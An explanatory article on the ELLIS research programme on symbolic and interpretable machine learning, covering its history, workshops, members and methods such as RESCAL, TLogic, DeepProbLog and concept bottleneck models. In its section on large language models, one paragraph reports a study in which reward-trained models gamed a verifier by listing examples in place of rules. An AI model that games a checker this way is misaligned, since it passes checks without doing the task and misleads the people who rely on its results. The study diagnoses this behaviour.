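# The ELLIS Research Programme on Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning

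## What the programme is, who runs it and what it has done

Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning is one of 16 research programmes of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers in Europe and Israel. Its members work on models that describe the world roughly as humans do, in terms of entities such as people and objects, the concepts that apply to them, and the relations between them. Volker Tresp, Kristian Kersting and Paolo Frasconi have directed the programme since ELLIS announced it in December 2020. Members do their research at their own universities and companies rather than in a shared laboratory. The programme gives them occasions to meet and a way to nominate colleagues for ELLIS's two selected ranks, Fellow and Scholar.

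### What an ELLIS research programme does

ELLIS's *Research* lists three pillars of the network: a doctoral and postdoctoral programme, research sites that join researchers who work in the same place, and research programmes that join researchers in different countries who share a subject. By mid-2026 the network had more than 2,300 members and 701 Fellows and Scholars in 21 countries, according to ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence*.

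ELLIS modelled its programmes on CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds small international groups. In an older description, ELLIS's *Programs*, each programme has a budget for two or three workshops a year, at which 10 to 15 Fellows and some invited guests meet for intensive discussion. ELLIS now asks new programmes to hold at least two workshops a year and expects them to pay from their own funds. It wants every Fellow and Scholar to attend at least one of these workshops. In early 2021, ELLIS told applicants to show who would cover travel to two workshops a year.

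Fellows are senior researchers, normally more than ten years past their doctorate, and Scholars are earlier in their careers. Existing Fellows from other countries score each nominee. Besides a strong publication record, ELLIS's *Guidelines for Evaluating Fellow and Scholar Nominations* require some effect on society outside academic work and real ties to other ELLIS researchers. Directors of local units can nominate as well as programmes, according to ELLIS's open call (ELLIS, 2025). Programmes make a fairly small share of the nominations, with 35 of the 355 across the network in 2025, according to ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025*.

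ELLIS hopes the meetings will lead to joint projects and papers, but a programme does not direct its members' research. A paper from Kersting's group in Darmstadt is therefore that group's own work, even if its subject overlaps with the programme's.

### Symbols, neural networks and two kinds of explanation

The word "symbolic" in the programme's name refers to knowledge written as discrete, readable names, relations and logical rules. A program might store the fact capital_of(Rome, Italy) and the rule that if X is the capital of Y, then X is located in Y. From these it can derive located_in(Rome, Italy). A person can read every step and delete the rule if it is wrong. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, and usually no single weight represents Rome. Neural networks work far better than symbolic programs on photographs and ordinary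 text, which are not already organised as discrete facts.

A neuro-symbolic model joins a neural network to symbolic representations or logical reasoning, with the aim of getting both advantages. In one common arrangement, the network converts a photograph into symbols (a cup, a table, the cup on the table), and a logical component reasons from them. Another connects the network to a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form subject, relation, object. In July 2025, 34 specialists spent a week on this second combination at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, in a seminar documented in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*.

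One reason for building such systems is the hope that people will be able to understand them. There are two quite different ways to pursue that hope. The first is to make a model interpretable by design, so that people can read the steps that lead to its output. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan using a few rules about income, debts and missed payments, the reason for the refusal is the rule that produced it, and anyone can look it up.

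Now suppose that the bank uses a large neural network. An analyst can raise the applicant's income a little, then lower the debts, record how the network's score changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training. It is also a second model that approximates the first. It may predict the network's scores for similar applicants but misdescribe how the network calculates them, and it may fail for less similar applicants. The advantage of this method is that an analyst can apply it to almost any model, including those not designed to be readable. Interpretability by design requires readable parts from the start, which limits what the designer can build and can reduce accuracy.

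Neuro-symbolic models may be only partly interpretable. A person may be able to read all the reasoning over symbols, but a neural network still has to turn pixels into those symbols. If it mistakes a shadow for a cup, the logic that follows will be easy to read but its conclusion will be wrong. The symbols themselves can also be hard to interpret. Leading models that work through human-understandable concepts represent each concept by a long list of learned numbers with no clear meaning, which puts their interpretability in doubt, Giuseppe Marra of KU Leuven wrote in a talk abstract in CRIL's *Workshop 1*, the programme of a meeting on neuro-symbolic AI. JKU's *Workshop on Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning* presents greater interpretability as one of the field's usual motivations, but whether a particular model achieves it depends on which of its steps a person can read.

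### Founding and directors

ELLIS announced the programme on 1 December 2020 as its 13th, with 13 Fellows and two Scholars (ELLIS, 2020). The programme also belonged to ELISE, an EU-funded network of AI research centres that worked closely with ELLIS until the project ended in 2024.

In its announcement, ELLIS counted 15 participating institutions but listed 16, among them the universities of Bologna, Bristol and Oxford, KU Leuven, the Technion in Israel, and two companies, Siemens and Facebook AI Research. The figure of 15 may be the number of people involved. Tresp holds posts at both Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) and Siemens, so 15 people could account for 16 institutions.

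The founding date is also uncertain in the published sources. The programme's own page, ELLIS's *Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives "January 12, 2020", almost eleven months before the announcement. The day and month were probably swapped, since 1 December 2020 is 01/12/2020 in the European short form, which an American would read as January 12. This inference fits ELLIS's notice for the first workshop, in June 2021, which still described the programme as newly established. The annual report gives "January 2020", but it dates all 16 programmes to January of one year or another, so the month is weak evidence.

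All three directors have worked on statistical relational learning, which combines probability with reasoning about individuals and their relations. Kersting is a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Frasconi at the University of Florence. Many standard methods treat each example as a separate row in a table. That works badly for a collection of scientific papers that cite each other, because the topic of one paper is evidence about the topics of its neighbours. A relational model can express this dependency as a general rule with a probability attached, such as "if paper A cites paper B, and B is about genetics, then A is about genetics with probability 0.7". The 0.7 is illustrative; a learning algorithm would estimate it from data. The same rule applies to every pair of papers in the collection, so the model needs a principled way to combine the evidence when one paper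 cites forty others.

Kersting wrote his doctorate on this subject at the University of Freiburg under Luc De Raedt. The resulting 2006 book attaches probabilities to the rules of inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples and background facts. Two years later, De Raedt, Frasconi, Kersting and Stephen Muggleton edited *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming*, an introduction to statistical relational learning that emphasises logic. Two of the three directors had therefore worked together on the programme's central theme twelve years before it existed. Tresp, the third, approached relational data more from the statistical side, through embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that represent entities inside a model.

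### The mission and the name

The mission statement closely reflects this background. It concerns machine learning that operates "at the human abstraction level". The topics ELLIS lists include learning from many kinds of relations, learning with knowledge graphs (including temporal ones, which attach a time to each fact), and extracting statistical and logical regularities from data. The methods include embeddings, neural networks that pass information along the links of a graph, analysing images as sets of related objects, neuro-symbolic programming and inductive logic programming.

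Interpretability is in the programme's title but not in its mission statement. The shorter mission statement in the annual report also omits it, although that report lists it among the aims of another programme, Human-centric Machine Learning. The listed methods do not guarantee interpretability either, because they include embeddings, which represent entities such as Rome as lists of numbers, as well as inductive logic programming, which produces readable rules.

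Interpretability appears in the description of a June 2024 workshop. The organisers added "interpretable and revisable AI via symbolic representations" to their usual list of topics, according to *Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning* from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where Tresp is a principal investigator. The wording suggests that they see interpretability more as a benefit of symbols than as a research subject. "Revisable" adds the idea that someone who can read a model's rules may also be able to correct them.

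### Workshops

Public notices document three workshops. The first was the online kick-off on 7 June 2021, for which ELLIS announced three public keynotes: Thomas Kipf of Google Brain on "Relational Structure Discovery", Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind on "The Compositional Turn in Deep Learning", and Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT on "Doing for our Robots what Nature did for Us". Kaelbling had supervised Kersting's postdoctoral work at MIT in 2007. Judging by their titles, the keynotes were about structure in what models learn, and none was specifically about explaining models.

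The next documented meeting was almost three years later, from 14 to 16 February 2024, when the three directors held a workshop at the Oberwolfach Research Institute for Mathematics in the Black Forest, funded by the state of Baden-Württemberg. The institute hosted three other ELLIS programmes between January and March of that year, according to MFO's *Training Activities at Oberwolfach in 2024*. Little information is available about the workshop's content. MCML's *ELLIS Workshop* (2024) repeats the topics of the mission statement and mentions "fruitful interactions", but names no talks or results.

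Tresp's and Kersting's teams organised the third workshop, which ran from morning until mid-afternoon on 28 June 2024 in Helsinki. It was one of four programme workshops at ELISE's closing conference, which drew 200 people in all, according to ELLIS's *Major European AI/ML Conference organised by ELISE held in Helsinki* (2024).

At two workshops a year, a programme that began in December 2020 would have held about twelve by now. Similar notices for 2022, 2023 and 2026 are missing, and none of the seven programme workshops ELLIS lists for 2025 was held by this programme. A further meeting could have gone unrecorded, because the programme's own page mentions Oberwolfach but not the other two. Other programmes also fall short, since sixteen programmes holding two workshops each would make 32 a year, far more than the seven listed for 2025. Still, some programmes have kept meeting. ELLIS's *Towards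 Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a two-day workshop that the Human-centric Machine Learning programme held in Alicante in May 2026.

Money may partly explain why the programme stopped meeting, though no source confirms this. Both 2024 workshops had outside support, and ELISE, which co-organised the second, ended in August that year.

### Members and the review of the programmes

According to ELLIS, the programme had 14 members at the end of 2025, from Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Israel and Belgium. The average ELLIS programme is slightly larger, with between 16 and 17. The programme had 15 members at its founding, when the list included the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, a country no longer represented.

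Only a few of the members are easy to identify. The founding announcement named just the directors and the institutions. Steffen Staab, who heads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at the University of Stuttgart, became a Fellow in 2024 on the programme's nomination, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Steffen Staab elected as an ELLIS Fellow* (2024). If the counts of 15 members in 2020 and 14 in 2025 cover the same ranks, at least two of the original 15 must have left. ELLIS's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a list of experts for journalists and others seeking comment, includes Eran Yahav of the Technion as a Fellow in this programme and Sören Auer as a Member in it, which is the network's general rank. It is unclear whether the 14 include people of that rank.

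The programme's future depends partly on a review of all 16 ELLIS programmes. ELLIS began the review in September 2025, after what it counted as five years of operation, and asked the programme directors for structured feedback on effectiveness, relevance and impact. In July 2026 ELLIS still described the area as under review and was not accepting proposals for new programmes. That month, TU Darmstadt's *ELLIS Unit Darmstadt* page still listed Kersting as co-director. In November 2026 ELLIS still listed all 16 programmes, including this one. It has not announced the outcome of the review.

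## Learning from entities, relations and logical rules

Knowledge graphs have large gaps. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) report in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* that Freebase, a graph that volunteers helped to build, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Much research on such graphs therefore concerns link prediction, which means using the recorded facts to estimate which missing ones are true. A model can do this with embeddings, logical rules or both, and the choice determines how much of its reasoning a person can read.

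### Embeddings: readable facts, unreadable numbers

Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, introduced an embedding method called RESCAL. It treats a knowledge graph as a stack of square tables, one for each relation, with a row and a column for every entity. A cell holds 1 if the graph contains the fact and 0 if it does not, so a false fact and an unknown one look the same. RESCAL then finds a much smaller set of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild all the tables. Its score for the fact that entity i has relation k to entity j is

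a_i^T R_k a_j

Here a_i is a short list of learned numbers for the subject, a_j is the list for the object, and R_k is a square table of learned weights for the relation. The T turns a_i into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. The formula multiplies each number in the subject's list by each number in the object's list and by the weight in R_k for that pair, then adds up the results.

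The 2015 review by Nickel and colleagues has an invented example with two numbers per entity. The first stands for "good actor" and the second for "prestigious award". The actor Alec Guinness has (0.9, 0.2) and the Academy Award has (0.2, 0.8). The table for receivedAward has the rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), and its one large weight links good actors to prestigious awards. The score for "Guinness received the Academy Award" is then

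0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.686

Nearly all of it comes from the second product, 0.648, so in this example the numbers do explain the score.

Real embeddings do not come with such labels, and RESCAL's mathematics does not favour features that can be labelled this way. Suppose we rotate all the entity lists by 45 degrees, as one might redraw the axes of a map. Guinness becomes (0.78, −0.49) and the Academy Award (0.71, 0.42). If the relation table changes to match, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.4), the score is still 0.686. Every other score also stays the same, so the rotated version fits the training data as well as the one in which the first number means "good actor". The review therefore calls learned features of this kind "typically hard to interpret".

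RESCAL spreads information through the graph because it gives an entity the same numbers in every fact. In the 2011 paper, Nickel and colleagues collected US presidents and vice presidents with their parties, hid the parties of a tenth of the people at a time, and had several methods rank the possible parties. The main clue was that presidents and their vice presidents mostly belong to the same party. RESCAL scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Random guessing scored 0.16, and CP, an older method that gives an entity different numbers as subject and as object, scored 0.44. RESCAL had evidently learned that presidents and their vice presidents tend to share a party, but the model contains no explicit statement of this pattern that a person could check or delete.

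### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming produces such statements. Suppose a program has the background facts that Anna is Ben's sister, Georg is Ben's brother, Ben is Clara's father, Dora is Emil's sister, and Emil is Felix's father. It also has two positive examples (Anna is Clara's aunt, Dora is Felix's aunt) and two negative ones (Georg is not Clara's aunt, Anna is not Felix's aunt). The task is to find a rule for "aunt".

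The program might first try "X is the aunt of Y if X is the sister of somebody". This covers both positive examples but also makes Anna the aunt of everyone, including Felix. A further condition repairs it:

aunt(X, Y) :- sister(X, Z), father(Z, Y).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". The rule now gives both positive examples and neither negative one. A reader can also see that the rule leaves out aunts who are the sister of a mother.

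*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kersting's group, gives the standard definition of success, which is that the background facts and the learned rules together must imply every positive example and no negative one. A program could meet this definition by storing the positive examples, such as "Anna is Clara's aunt" and "Dora is Felix's aunt", without learning anything about aunts. Inductive logic programming systems usually guard against this by preferring short, general rules.

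### Forecasting events with TLogic

Strict rules work poorly for political events, where almost every regularity has exceptions. *TLogic* (Liu, Ma et al., 2021), from Tresp's group at Siemens and LMU, learns rules from a temporal knowledge graph and attaches a confidence value to each. Its data come from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a collection of dated international events such as visits, threats and telephone calls.

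To learn a rule, TLogic picks a recorded event, such as one politician consulting another. From there it walks at random through the graph, moving only to events of the same date or earlier, until it returns to the first politician. It then replaces the names and dates with variables. One resulting rule is that if X discusses something with Y by telephone, X will later consult Y. TLogic calculates a rule's confidence by sampling up to 500 cases in which the "if" part held and finding the share in which the "then" part followed.

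In the paper's example, the task is to forecast whom Angela Merkel would consult on 9 August 2014. The graph records a telephone call between Merkel and Barack Obama on 22 July, so the telephone rule, with a confidence of 0.57, predicts Obama. A longer rule, with a confidence of 0.50, also predicts Obama, based on a wish to meet announced in May and two consultations in July. TLogic treats agreement between rules as extra support. The two confidences alone would give a combined score of 1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.785, but the score also depends on how recent the earlier events are. Obama was the correct answer, and the explanation consists of the rules and the dated events that triggered them.

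This explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot misdescribe the model as a post-hoc explanation can. However, a confidence of 0.57 means only that a consultation followed at some later time in the data in 57% of the sampled cases. It does not predict the day of the consultation or show that the telephone call caused it. A person can read any single rule but would struggle to read them all, since in one setting TLogic learned 7,858 rules of length one and 11,718 of length three from the 2014 events.

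In the paper's tests, readability did not reduce accuracy. The table compares TLogic with the two strongest of the ten other methods. In the mean reciprocal rank, a correct answer counts as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third, and so on.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank: 2014 | 2018 | 2005–2015 | Correct answer first: 2014 | 2018 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Net | 0.383 | 0.288 | 0.430 | 28.7% | 19.1% | 31.3% |
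| xERTE | 0.408 | 0.293 | 0.466 | 32.7% | 21.0% | 37.8% |
| TLogic | 0.430 | 0.298 | 0.470 | 33.6% | 20.5% | 36.2% |

On two of the datasets, the lead over xERTE is small, and xERTE more often ranks the correct answer first. xERTE also came from Tresp's group, and it explains its forecasts by showing the relevant part of the graph.

Rules had a clearer advantage on new data. Donald Trump appears in the 2018 events but not in those of 2014, so an embedding model trained on 2014 has no representation of him and needs retraining. Rules use variables such as X and Y instead of names, so they also apply to entities that weren't in the training data. When Liu and colleagues applied rules from 2014 to the events of 2018, the mean reciprocal rank fell only from 0.298 to 0.292, although the later graph has more than three times as many entities.

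### Adding two handwritten digits

TLogic needs data that somebody has already turned into symbols. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues at KU Leuven, Cardiff and Ghent wanted a logic program that could start from images. In *DeepProbLog* (2018), they extended ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities, so that a neural network can supply some of those probabilities.

Their best-known test uses pairs of handwritten digits. The training data give only the sum of each pair and never say which digit an image shows. A person writes the rule for addition:

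addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

X and Y are the images, X2 and Y2 are the digits in them, and Z is the sum. For each image, the network gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2, and the second image 0.4 of being a 1 and 0.6 of being a 2. The sum is 3 if the digits are 1 and 2, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 2 and 1, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability of a sum of 3 is therefore 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. A sum of 2 has probability 0.32, and a sum of 4 has probability 0.12.

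The same calculation trains the network. If the labelled sum is 3, only those two cases remain possible, and the first accounts for 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%, of their combined probability. Training therefore raises the network's probability that the first image is a 1 (from 0.80 towards 0.86) and that the second is a 2 (from 0.60 towards 0.86). Over thousands of pairs, the network learns to recognise individual digits without having labels for them.

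The built-in knowledge of addition matters most when data are scarce. An extended account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), compares the system with an ordinary neural network that chooses directly among the 19 possible sums, a baseline based on an idea the paper credits to Frasconi. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog was right 97% of the time and the ordinary network 93%. With 3,000 pairs the figures were 92% and 78%, and with 300 they were 67% and 24%, though DeepProbLog's results at that size varied widely between runs. The trained digit recogniser also achieved 93% accuracy on sums of two-digit numbers without further training.

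A person can read the addition rule and the probabilities it uses, but the rule does not guarantee that the network labels images of the digit 1 as 1. When the sum was also given as an image, the network learned to label every digit 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers corrected this by changing the training objective.

### The cost of considering every case

Two digits give only 100 combinations, but thirty independent facts that may each be true or false give more than a billion, and exact probabilistic reasoning has to account for all of them. To avoid listing them one by one, ProbLog finds the facts relevant to the question, writes them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results.

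Building the circuit takes most of the computing time. For digit addition, it took about 0.01 seconds per example, five times as long as running the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds to run them. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* reduces this time by storing circuits for reuse. In digit addition, all pairs with the same sum need the same circuit with different probabilities, so 19 circuits cover the whole task. This helps when questions repeat the same structure, but the first circuit for a large problem may still take too long to build.

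Knowledge graphs make the problem worse. The aunt rule has three variables, and in a graph of 3,000 people there are 27 billion ways to fill them. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI*, by researchers from Siena, Pisa and KU Leuven, attributes this combinatorial explosion to deriving every possible substitution. A system can use only some of the substitutions, but it may then miss some conclusions.

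Another way to save computation is to keep only the best case instead of adding up all of them. Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning*, do this in a system developed mainly at the University of Siena, one of the programme's founding institutions. The system takes an embedding model's scores for individual facts and repeatedly applies rules to them. If several rules support a conclusion, it uses only the one with the highest score. In the digit example, a method of this kind that multiplied the probabilities within each case would give a sum of 3 a score of 0.48 instead of its true probability of 0.56. But each conclusion has a single line of support, which a reader can trace back as a proof. In one proof, person 1352 is the husband of person 1220 because 1352 is the father of 1254, who is the son of 1220.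 A reader can see that this proof could fail, since parents need not be married.

The researchers kept the rule sets small, with 48 rules for a graph of family relations and 28 for a graph of relations between English words. The rules could prove only 77% of the test questions on the family graph and 40% on the word graph. On the word graph, the system reached a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.38, the same as the embedding model it builds on. AnyBURL, a program that learns rules automatically, reached about 0.47 with more than 75,000 rules. On the provable questions alone, the Siena system scored 0.938 and the embedding model 0.933, so the rules mainly made good answers traceable and did little to improve them. The rules did raise accuracy on a geography task that requires several steps of reasoning, from 0.866 to as much as 0.983.

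Researchers disagree about whether AnyBURL's rules are interpretable. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) places such rule learners among the methods whose representations people should be able to understand, while Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues call the rules complex and hard to understand. It is reasonable to call a single short rule interpretable and a collection of 75,000 hard to understand. The Siena proofs are also limited, because they start from an embedding model's scores and people can't see how the model produces them. A related paper, *Distilling KGE black boxes into interpretable NeSy models* (Castellano Ontiveros, Giannini and Diligenti, 2025), uses logical proofs to explain an embedding model after it has been trained.

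### The challenge from large language models

Large language models can answer questions about people and events without anyone building a graph or writing a rule, so graphs and rules may seem unnecessary. On accuracy, good evidence supports this view. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) reports that systems based on language models now achieve the best results in forecasting on temporal knowledge graphs, the task on which TLogic did well in 2021. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) finds that models trained to reason step by step are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning follows the rules of textbook logic.

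The same study finds that they do much worse where everyday reasoning departs from those rules, but this is little reason to prefer logic programs. If a parent says "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five euros", most children understand that they will not get the money unless they mow. That conclusion does not follow in textbook logic, so a strict logic program would not reach it either.

Tasks in which a model has to discover a rule provide better evidence for keeping explicit rules. Helff and colleagues generated 19,000 puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must write a logical rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones. A logic program then runs the rule on the examples. The language models of 2025 usually wrote valid rules, but the rules were often wrong. Reasoning models did better but cost more than $300 per 1,000 puzzles. Training on the puzzles doubled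 the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that badly structured step-by-step reasoning could make models worse at discovering rules. Newer models have since replaced those systems, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026), also from Kersting's group, reported that models trained this way, with automatically checked rewards, systematically stopped looking for rules. Instead of writing "trains with a red car go east", they listed which individual trains go east. Such lists exploit the loophole in the definition of inductive logic programming, and a checker that only tests the given examples accepts them. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the reward and not to a failure of understanding, so greater ability would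 not obviously cure it. They could diagnose it because the models had to write their answers in logical form, where a list of trains is visibly different from a rule and stops working when someone renames the trains.

Explicit rules are therefore still useful when people need to check what a model has learned, even if a language model predicts better. They can also help test language models. *Beyond Known Facts* tests whether models can extract facts from text when they have not already memorised those facts. It uses TLogic to generate plausible future facts and a language model to turn them into sentences. TLogic was chosen partly because it is simple and partly to keep the biases of language-model forecasters out of the test. Other researchers combine the two approaches in one forecasting system. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes systems that rely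 on a language model alone from those that combine one with knowledge-graph embeddings.

Tresp's group still focuses on knowledge graphs, including temporal ones, and is investigating "synergies with large language models", according to MCML's *Research Group Volker Tresp*. None of the 2026 papers listed on that page has knowledge graphs in its title, and many are about language-model agents, images or video. One of them, *Memory-R1*, whose authors include Tresp and Kersting, is about training language-model agents to manage and use memories.

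## Models that reason through human-named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black beak", and then derives its answer from those predictions alone. In DeepProbLog, a person writes the rule that leads from the digits to their sum. A concept bottleneck model usually learns that second step from data as well. The standard version comes from outside the ELLIS programme. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it by two functions:

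c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph, and g is a neural network that scores each concept on a fixed list. The function f turns those scores into the answer y, often by a simple weighted sum. Because f receives only the scores, the photograph can affect the answer only through them.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and g gives a photograph 0.97 for "black feathers", 0.95 for "black beak" and 0.2 for "large". Both species are black, so f doesn't use the first two scores. It calculates 4 × large − 2 and outputs "raven" if the result is positive and "crow" otherwise. Here the result is −1.2, so the output is "crow". If a birdwatcher sees that the bird is large and replaces 0.2 with 1, the result becomes 2 and the output changes to "raven". These numbers are invented, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues use the same two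 species in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022).

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. A model that learned g and f together named the right species 80% of the time, compared with 83% for an ordinary neural network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs and narrowed joints, the bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis at least as well as the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers copied the correct values from the dataset instead of asking a radiologist, so the result shows what an expert who makes no mistakes could achieve.

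### Correcting the reasons

Correcting one concept score fixes one answer, but the model will make the same mistake on the next photograph. Kersting's group in Darmstadt looked for corrections that change the model itself. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated images containing a deliberate shortcut that lets a model get the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

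The smaller version has three classes of images. Every image in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images, so a model that has learned "large grey cube" will do well in training and badly in the test. In the second class, the material of a small sphere is misleading in a similar way. The third class has no such misleading feature.

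The group's model converts an image into a table of objects, with the size, shape, colour and material of each. A second neural network classifies the image from this table. A standard technique then estimates how much each entry in the table contributed to the answer, so a user can see, for example, that "grey" mattered and mark it as irrelevant. Further training penalises the network for relying on entries the user has rejected. The explanation is still a post-hoc estimate of what a neural network does, but it refers to properties a person can name.

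| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| The same, with corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Object-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, with corrected explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Heat maps, which highlight the important regions of an image, helped very little. A highlighted cube looks the same whether the network used its shape or its colour, so a user cannot use the heat map to make the network ignore only the colour.

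The corrections came from a simulated user who supplied the true rule for every class, and real users may not know these rules. Stammer and colleagues also tried a single general instruction, never to use the colour grey. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to 84%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 82% to 83%. This implies that average accuracy on the other two classes fell from about 96% to 83%, so a correction that is right about one shortcut can evidently make the model less accurate on other classes.

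### The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

The researchers deliberately put the shortcut in CLEVR-Hans, but Kersting's group later found one that nobody had planted. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes programs called SCoBots, which learned to play nine Atari video games by trial and error. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary neural networks, or better, on every game.

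In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The SCoBot's decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball closely. The correlation between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%.

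To check this interpretation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would have led a user to believe that the networks were playing for sensible reasons.

The researchers fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the SCoBot. The new version could play with the opponent visible or hidden. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, so the problem had not been apparent from the normal score.

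This is good evidence that readable concepts can reveal a shortcut that heat maps miss, but the conditions were favourable. The SCoBots got their objects almost without error from the game's memory instead of recognising them on the screen. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated imperfect recognition, versions that kept the neural network instead of the decision tree still learned comparable play in all but one game. The list of relations also has gaps. Ms. Pac-Man, for example, requires finding a way through a maze, which distances and speeds between objects do not describe.

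### More accurate concepts that are harder to read

If the list of concepts leaves out size, a bottleneck model cannot tell a crow from a raven in the example above. Designers could give f extra, unnamed numbers from the photograph, but f may then rely on those so much that correcting the named concepts has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who include researchers at Siena and KU Leuven, proposed Concept Embedding Models to avoid this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

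Their model represents each concept by two lists of numbers, both calculated from the photograph. One list, c⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, c⁻, for its being absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to f:

p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If p for "white wings" is 0.1, f receives a mixture of 10% c⁺ and 90% c⁻. If a person sees white wings and sets p to 1, f receives only c⁺. During training, the model makes such corrections at random so that f learns to respond to them.

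The extra numbers improved accuracy most where the concepts were incomplete. When sorting photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using only six concepts, the model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. But the numbers are hard to interpret. The lists for "white wings" were similar for birds of the same species, so they also contained information about the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a sign that the model has learned rich concepts. But it also means that f uses information missing from the explanation, which shows the reader only "white wings: yes". In the talk abstract mentioned earlier, Giuseppe Marra, who co-wrote the paper, doubted that such lists are interpretable.

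### When concepts carry more than their names

Simple scores can also carry hidden information. Suppose g usually gives "curved beak" a score of 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for another. Both scores indicate a curved beak, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of learning from labelled concepts.

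*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy beyond the highest achievable from the true concepts. This gain seems large on the bird photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) finds that classifiers trained on the true concepts identify about 37% of the birds, while published concept models usually exceed 70%.

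The 37% probably refers to labels for individual photographs. Koh and colleagues instead gave all birds of a species the same labels, by majority vote. When they trained f on those labels alone, the complete model still reached 76%. With species-level labels, however, a beak can be labelled "curved" even when it is hidden in the photograph, and the network can then get the concept right only by recognising the species from something else.

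Leakage also weakens corrections. If the score for "curved beak" really reflects the bird's species, f learns to treat it as evidence of species. When a person corrects the score to match the beak, f receives a number that no longer means what it meant in training. Koh and colleagues saw a case of this with the knee X-rays, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error of a model trained mainly to get the final answer right.

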